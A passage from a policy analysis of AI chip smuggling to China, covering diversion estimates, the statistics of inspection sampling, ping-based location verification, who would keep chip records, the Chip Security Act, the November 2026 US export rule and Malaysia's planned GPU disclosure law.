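Epoch estimated the undetected part in two ways and gave the results in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. One method starts with the public allegations, discounts them for errors, and scales them up for undetected cases. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25 percent of diversion, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent. It based these numbers partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

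The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by how many chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and scaled up the result to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives about 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both have wide ranges, and a few of the same smuggling cases appear in the evidence for each.

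Earlier estimates are similar. Researchers at CNAS estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 216,000 for 2025. These add little confirmation, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Customs data is more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap would be worth around 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch's figures for the Super Micro case. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, as with the UN Register, and the data doesn't identify individual chips.

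The American nonprofit C4ADS, by contrast, counts only chips that appear explicitly in records. Its findings, described in Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, include 56 chips worth $1.7 million that reached China through research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. Such a count gives a minimum for the channels it covers but is much too narrow to measure the whole trade.

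If Epoch's median is roughly right, false mismatches matter much less. If 6 percent of 5 million chips were diverted, there would be 300,000 real mismatches, and the 15,000 false ones would be less than 5 percent of all mismatches. The difficulty would then be finding enough investigators. If smugglers took only 0.05 percent, there would be 2,500 real mismatches, and six out of seven queries would lead to a clerical error.

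### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of comparing every record. If 0.5 percent of the chips are missing, the chance of finding at least one missing chip in a sample of 598 is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 95 percent

That seems a small effort for 5 million chips. The calculation assumes that chips go missing independently, that inspectors choose chips at random from the exporters' lists, and that they always recognize when one is missing.

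The first assumption is usually false, because smugglers tend to sell whole servers. If eight chips disappear together, checking all eight in a server reveals no more than checking one. Inspectors who check about the same number of chips in 75 servers then have a much smaller chance of success:

1 − 0.995⁷⁵ ≈ 31 percent

How the inspectors choose their sample therefore matters as much as its size:

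| What goes missing | What inspectors check | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Single chips | 598 chips | 95% |
| Whole eight-chip servers | Every chip in 75 servers | 31% |
| Whole eight-chip servers | One chip in each of 598 servers | 95% |
| Whole 72-chip racks | Every chip in 9 racks | 4% |

Checking one chip in each of many servers works well whether smugglers take single chips or whole servers. But inspectors then have to open or switch on 598 servers instead of 75, and those servers could be in hundreds of data centers.

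Inspectors could travel less by checking every chip at a few sites, but they could miss the sites where chips have disappeared. If all 25,000 missing chips came from ten of 1,000 data centers, inspectors visiting 20 at random would have only an 18 percent chance of reaching any of the ten. Erich Grunewald gives a range of a handful to 10,000 GPUs per smuggling operation, which suggests that such concentration is realistic. Using the mismatches in the records to decide which sites to visit would make more sense.

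Inspectors may also fail to recognize that a chip is missing. Allen's *Written Testimony* cites a December 2024 investigation by the technology news site The Information. It found that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China and attached them to other servers. If inspectors recognize only half of such substitutes, they have a 78 percent chance of finding one in a sample of 598, and would need a sample of 1,197 to bring the chance back to 95 percent.

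A sample could at least help settle the argument about how much diversion there is. Inspectors who check one chip in each of 598 random servers should find about three missing if 0.5 percent of all chips are missing, and about 36 if 6 percent are. Finding three would not give a precise estimate, since the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.5 percent, but it would be enough to reject a rate of 6 percent.

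### Pings, inspections and inventory tools

Visiting hundreds of data centers is expensive, which is one reason to check chips remotely. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares methods of locating chips on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

CSET favours "ping-based location verification", in which landmark servers at known locations send challenges to a chip and time its replies. Inspectors would investigate suspicious results in person. CSET considers pings and physical inspections the most feasible methods, and rates pings as more robust than inventory tools, video inspections, mail-in hardware inspections and other kinds of geolocation.

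An inventory tool such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is easy to run every day, so it should do well on repeatability. It probably does worse on verifiability and security, because the operator controls the software, and even a signed answer doesn't prove where the chip is unless someone measures how long the answer takes to arrive.

Remote video has a similar weakness. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an operator could stage a video inspection or fake the pictures with AI. It describes in-person visits as effective, but so costly and labour-intensive that governments should reserve them mainly for high-risk exports.

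CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". It finds pings more cost-effective than physical inspections and expects them to scale better as the number of chips grows. IAPS's earlier estimate of less than $1 million for several years was more optimistic.

The size of the network may explain part of the difference. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Spread over 500 landmarks and three years, $1 million is about $670 per landmark per year, which seems low for a secure server. IAPS's figure is more believable for a small network around the countries where smuggling is most likely. But even a $10 million system would add only $2 to the price of each chip if 5 million chips shared the cost.

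The computing load is small too. If 20 million chips each answered one challenge a day, the system would handle about 230 answers a second. The main expense would again be people, who have to follow up suspicious results. Mulligan describes BIS as badly underfunded and doubts that it could act on the leads without more staff.

The results would also be imprecise. IAPS says that timing can locate a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the method. That is often precise enough to tell countries apart, but not two data centers in the same city. CSET believes that location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

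Pings also don't remove the need for records. CSET wants one organization to know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, which requires a record for each chip. If accelerator 1001 isn't on any list, no one will notice that it never responds to pings. And if one Malaysian company sells a chip to another in the same city, a ping won't reveal the sale.

Older chips are another gap. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia expected to offer its location feature first on Blackwell chips and was exploring ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Epoch's estimates imply that about two-thirds of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 were from those older generations, which a Blackwell-only check would have missed.

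## Who would keep the chip records, and who would have to report?

A location check only helps if somebody knows where each chip is supposed to be. Under the US export rules in force in early December 2026, suppliers had to report how many chips they shipped, but not the serial numbers. A bill close to passing at that time would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported product. For export controls, the best custodian is probably an independent registry that BIS certifies. A treaty would need a different arrangement, because no state would accept a registry accountable to the other side.

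### Four possible custodians

| Custodian | Access to the facts | Conflict of interest | Risk of leaking locations | If the record-holder closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company keeps its own records | Only its own purchases and sales | Severe for a company that diverts chips | Low, because no single file shows everything | The records may vanish |
| Chip designer | Excellent at the factory, poor after resale | It sells to the companies it would report | It learns where its customers, some of them competitors, keep their chips | A large designer will probably last, but a start-up may not |
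| Government agency | Strong over domestic exporters, weak abroad | No sales to lose, but foreign states may suspect spying | High, because one theft exposes every site | The records survive |
| Independent or international body | Whatever contracts or a treaty oblige others to report | Small, if chip companies don't choose or control it | High, for the same reason | It needs a successor and a backup copy |

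The American gun system mostly leaves records with companies, which works because licensed sellers must hand over their files when they close. A shell company in Malaysia that disappears after one deal would not hand over its files. If it diverted the chips itself, the only record of the next buyer would be lost.

A chip designer such as Nvidia already has the serial numbers and usually knows the first buyer, but it can lose track of chips when others resell them, as apparently happened with Megaspeed. I worry more about the designer's commercial interest in large cases than in small ones, because reporting a major customer could cost it billions of dollars in sales.

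BIS doesn't have that problem and can compel American exporters to answer. But foreign data center operators, and especially foreign armies, would not want a US agency to hold a complete list of their sites. An independent body could reassure them somewhat, though hackers could steal its list just as easily.

### One entity for each chip's whole life

CSET recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, checking that it is there and reporting when it isn't. The entity would stay responsible however often the chip changed hands. CSET names BIS, the chip designers and trusted third parties as candidates.

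Suppose a server maker sells accelerator 1001 to a company in Johor, which sells it to a second company in Penang, which claims to have sold it to a third. If each seller has to answer only for its own customer, the server maker can truthfully say that 1001 went to Johor, and nobody has to find out whether the third company exists. A single entity responsible for 1001 through every sale would have to check that the third company is real.

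The drawback is that an honest company that forgets to report a resale will look like a smuggler until someone calls to check. Requiring both the buyer and the seller to report each sale would help, because the entity would then usually hear from at least one of them.

To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers that time the chips' replies and report the results. A designer could then be responsible for its chips without controlling measurements that might implicate a valuable customer. At first, regulators would let each responsible entity choose its own checking method. After a testing period, BIS could require the methods that worked best or continue to let entities choose.

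The argument for an independent operator also applies to the records. The designer could supply the identifiers, and a certified third party could hold the list of locations. BIS could look up individual chips, as ATF looks up guns through NTC Connect, and could receive a report of every unexplained mismatch. A sealed backup held by BIS would protect the records if the third party went bankrupt.

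### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that go abroad. An amended draft from July 2025, the House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the options:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certifications by a US-based company that it can account for all its chips and controls them securely
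- location pings through a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that the Commerce Department finds can verify location with significant confidence

News reports call the second option "attestation", but here a company signs the statement, not a chip.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes from the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the quoted text gives the deadlines clearly. If the bill became law in December 2026 with those deadlines unchanged, the latest dates would be:

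| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a mechanism for exported chips | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce issues a final rule on reporting failed checks | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days for each of the first two steps. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which gives cheaters time to prepare. The Super Micro allegations support this objection, since prosecutors say the conspirators set out dummy servers before inspectors arrived.

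The duty to report has become stronger, at least on paper. Under the July 2025 draft, licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip had gone astray or been tampered with. Under the March 2026 text, someone must tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of countries of concern, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. A chip that does not respond could therefore trigger a report. If BIS sets the grace period too short, it will receive thousands of reports about chips that are merely switched off.

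Neither version requires a chip registry. Under the 2025 draft, Commerce "may" keep a record of each product, its location and its current end user, and may require licence holders to supply the information. According to Rehman, the record is still optional in the 2026 text. The 2025 draft's definition of a product also includes whole computers, so Commerce could record every exported server without listing the accelerators inside.

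Without the record, the mechanism would provide fairly limited information, because the March text requires it to show only whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, not whether the chip is still with its approved user.

Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence authorization act with "minimal changes". Both chambers still had to pass the final act, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the bill's chances looked good. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November, however, that the White House had not endorsed the bill.

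### The November 2026 export rule

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, except for deals that involve only preapproved companies.

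The licence requirement also covers transfers *within* the five countries. If one Malaysian company wants to sell restricted accelerators to another, it generally has to ask BIS first, so BIS should have paperwork for each lawful resale. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with US investigators. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Both the review and the threats give Malaysia and the other four countries a reason to collect better records.

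Companies with US headquarters or a US parent don't need this licence, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the report's contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the export classification, the product name and stock code (SKU), the computing power, the quantity and the date. The list doesn't include serial numbers, and every accelerator of the same model has the same SKU.

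The form is much more detailed than an entry in the UN Register, but it is still an aggregate record. The supplier normally knows the serial numbers of the servers it ships, and the server maker knows which accelerators are inside, so BIS could easily improve the form by requiring both as an attachment. The monthly reports would then supply the exporter's list, at least for the sales they cover.

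A second part of the rule applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence if they know chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100s. If a data center won't or can't provide enough information about its customers, the exporter must resolve that before shipping. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

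A holder can break this part of the rule without moving a chip. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer that needs a licence. A registry that recorded only holders and sites would not show that change. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for everything in the rule, because the agency had advised that renting out computing power was outside its export regulations. That doubt probably matters less for the five-country licence, which concerns physical goods.

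### Malaysia's list of GPU imports

Malaysia may soon collect figures from the data centers that use the chips. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that he also wants to know who the operators are, which large cloud companies are behind them and where the sites are. Malaysia has approved 117 data-center projects, and 55 have begun operating.

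The duty to declare GPUs will cover only those subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to present a data-center bill to parliament in 2027. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some rent out only the building and power, and may not know who uses the chips. He wants a secure reporting channel in place first.

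Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that Johari did not say whether operators would have to disclose models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. The electricity figures can't replace serial numbers. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, so accelerators drawing 7 megawatts could be 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, even before allowing for cooling and idle chips.

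Malaysia does not yet have even the totals. On 1 December Johari told parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* quotes him as saying, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The new US licences and monthly reports should contain many of the names he wants, though BIS may consider them confidential.

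In return, Johari has said that American officials can ask his government if they need confirmation about chips in Malaysia. This is close to a tracing request under the International Tracing Instrument, but Malaysia would need better records to answer one. He has also told Malaysian journalists that investigators would look for re-exports in shipping manifests, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Manifests wouldn't identify servers that a smuggler had declared as "computer components".

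### Chips or totals?

| Measure | Who reports | What the report identifies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS monthly reports | Suppliers of US-based companies in the five countries | A total for each product and transaction | In force |
| Chip Security Act mechanism | Depends on Commerce's final rule | Each chip if it answers pings, but perhaps only a total if auditors count | Not yet law |
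| Chip Security Act record | Licence holders, if Commerce asks | Each product, which may be a server | Not yet law, and optional |
| Malaysian disclosure | Data centers | A total, unless the law adds serial numbers | Planned for 2027 |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Cloud companies outside the United States | Each enrolled GPU | Announced company policy |

Only one measure in the table is certain to identify individual chips, but it belongs to a private company and covers only the chips that customers enrol. The US reports and the Malaysian disclosures could be a first step toward comparing what exporters and data centers report. But if the two governments exchanged their figures today, they would be comparing totals, as the UN Register does.

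### Objections to mandatory tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

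Foster's word alone would be weak evidence that tracking is feasible, because he wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's later decision to require tracking software at foreign cloud companies is stronger evidence that basic tracking is feasible, since Nvidia is the largest supplier. The association has a better case if it means that tracking can't be made to work against a determined cheat, but the bill calls for reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable".

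Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that a chip's location alone reveals little, because a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is true, and it is why the November rule includes questions about a data center's customers. Hoefer also expects honest companies to bear most of the cost while smugglers find ways around the system. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* replies that companies can choose whichever method suits them. Rehman thinks Commerce will choose the method. The requirement Rehman quotes doesn't specify who chooses, so the cost to companies will depend heavily on how Commerce writes the rule.

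Other critics fear surveillance. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, warns in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the bill raises the possibility of "workload verification", meaning checks on what customers run on their chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, answers that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That describes the 2025 draft better than the 2026 text, under which an unexplained failure is enough to require a report. If Commerce used its power to keep a record, the government would have all the location data too.

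The Action Fund is more convincing on back doors. It contrasts the bill with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for American officials to read private messages. A ping reveals nothing about the data on a chip and, as Transformer notes, doesn't give its exact location. The 2025 draft also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or to weaken a chip's cybersecurity. That wording doesn't forbid Commerce to do either, though, and a future Congress could go further. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, verified before they could connect, so foreign buyers have some reason to worry about American control.

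Flynn also predicts that Chinese companies would advertise "tracking-free" chips and win customers in friendly countries. He would rather give BIS more money and staff. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects the opposite effect on sales. He argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that verification would let the United States ship more chips to "semi-trusted" countries. Neither offers sales data. I find Burga more persuasive about the near term, because Chinese makers have had trouble producing enough accelerators and a buyer in Malaysia now needs a US licence anyway. Flynn's worry will become more serious if Chinese supply improves. More staff at BIS would help under either plan, since somebody has to investigate the leads.

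Beijing has repeatedly denounced this bill and two related ones as attempts to weaponize trade and technology, The Korea Times reports. It is objecting to the export controls as a whole, so we can't tell from this what China would think of a registry that covered American chips too.

### When the importer is a treaty partner

Under export controls, the United States can demand information because it can withhold the chips. A data center that refuses to identify its customers may not get its next shipment. This threat carries less weight with a state that has agreed to limit its computing power, because that state already has chips, some of them made domestically. It will also want the same information about the other side's chips.

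The exporter would therefore have to declare its own stock. None of the measures in the table covers chips that an American company buys and uses in the United States, although most of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has probably ended up there. US officials already ask about domestic sales in one case. Under a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), a chip maker's shipments of certain products to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. To comply, a company has to count both, but again only as totals.

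Even with serial numbers, the chips a country keeps would be harder to check than the ones it exports. Companies in two countries would report an exported chip, but when Nvidia sells to an American data center, both reports would come from companies under the same government, which could order them to leave out the same 20,000 chips. Foreign suppliers' records offer a partial check. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's dies, so its production records could show how many chips to expect. But China might not accept a Taiwanese company's records as independent, and there may be no foreign record of the dies China makes for its own chips.

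States would also insist on a right to refuse some questions, as they did in the International Tracing Instrument. When a state refuses to answer a question about a gun, the trace ends. An agreement on computing power could instead count any chips a state won't discuss as in use, and include them in its total. Suppose a state is allowed 100,000 accelerators. It accounts for 90,000 and declines to say where another 15,000 on the exporters' lists are. The other states would treat it as having 105,000, so it would have to show that at least 5,000 of the 15,000 were not in use, or give up enough chips to meet the limit. It could still keep a military site secret, as long as its total stayed within the limit.

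This works only for chips that appear on someone else's list. If a state makes a chip itself and doesn't declare it, nobody else knows to ask about it, so the state can stay silent without refusing a request.

Neither BIS nor its Chinese equivalent would be acceptable to both sides as custodian of the records, and both sides might hesitate to show an international body where their data centers are. Private matching would reduce what each has to reveal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a data center that both sides have verified and that runs computations without exposing the inputs. The data center is meant mainly for checking AI activities, but it could also compare chip lists and release only the mismatches. Each state would keep its own full records, and a joint body would need to see only the identifiers in dispute.
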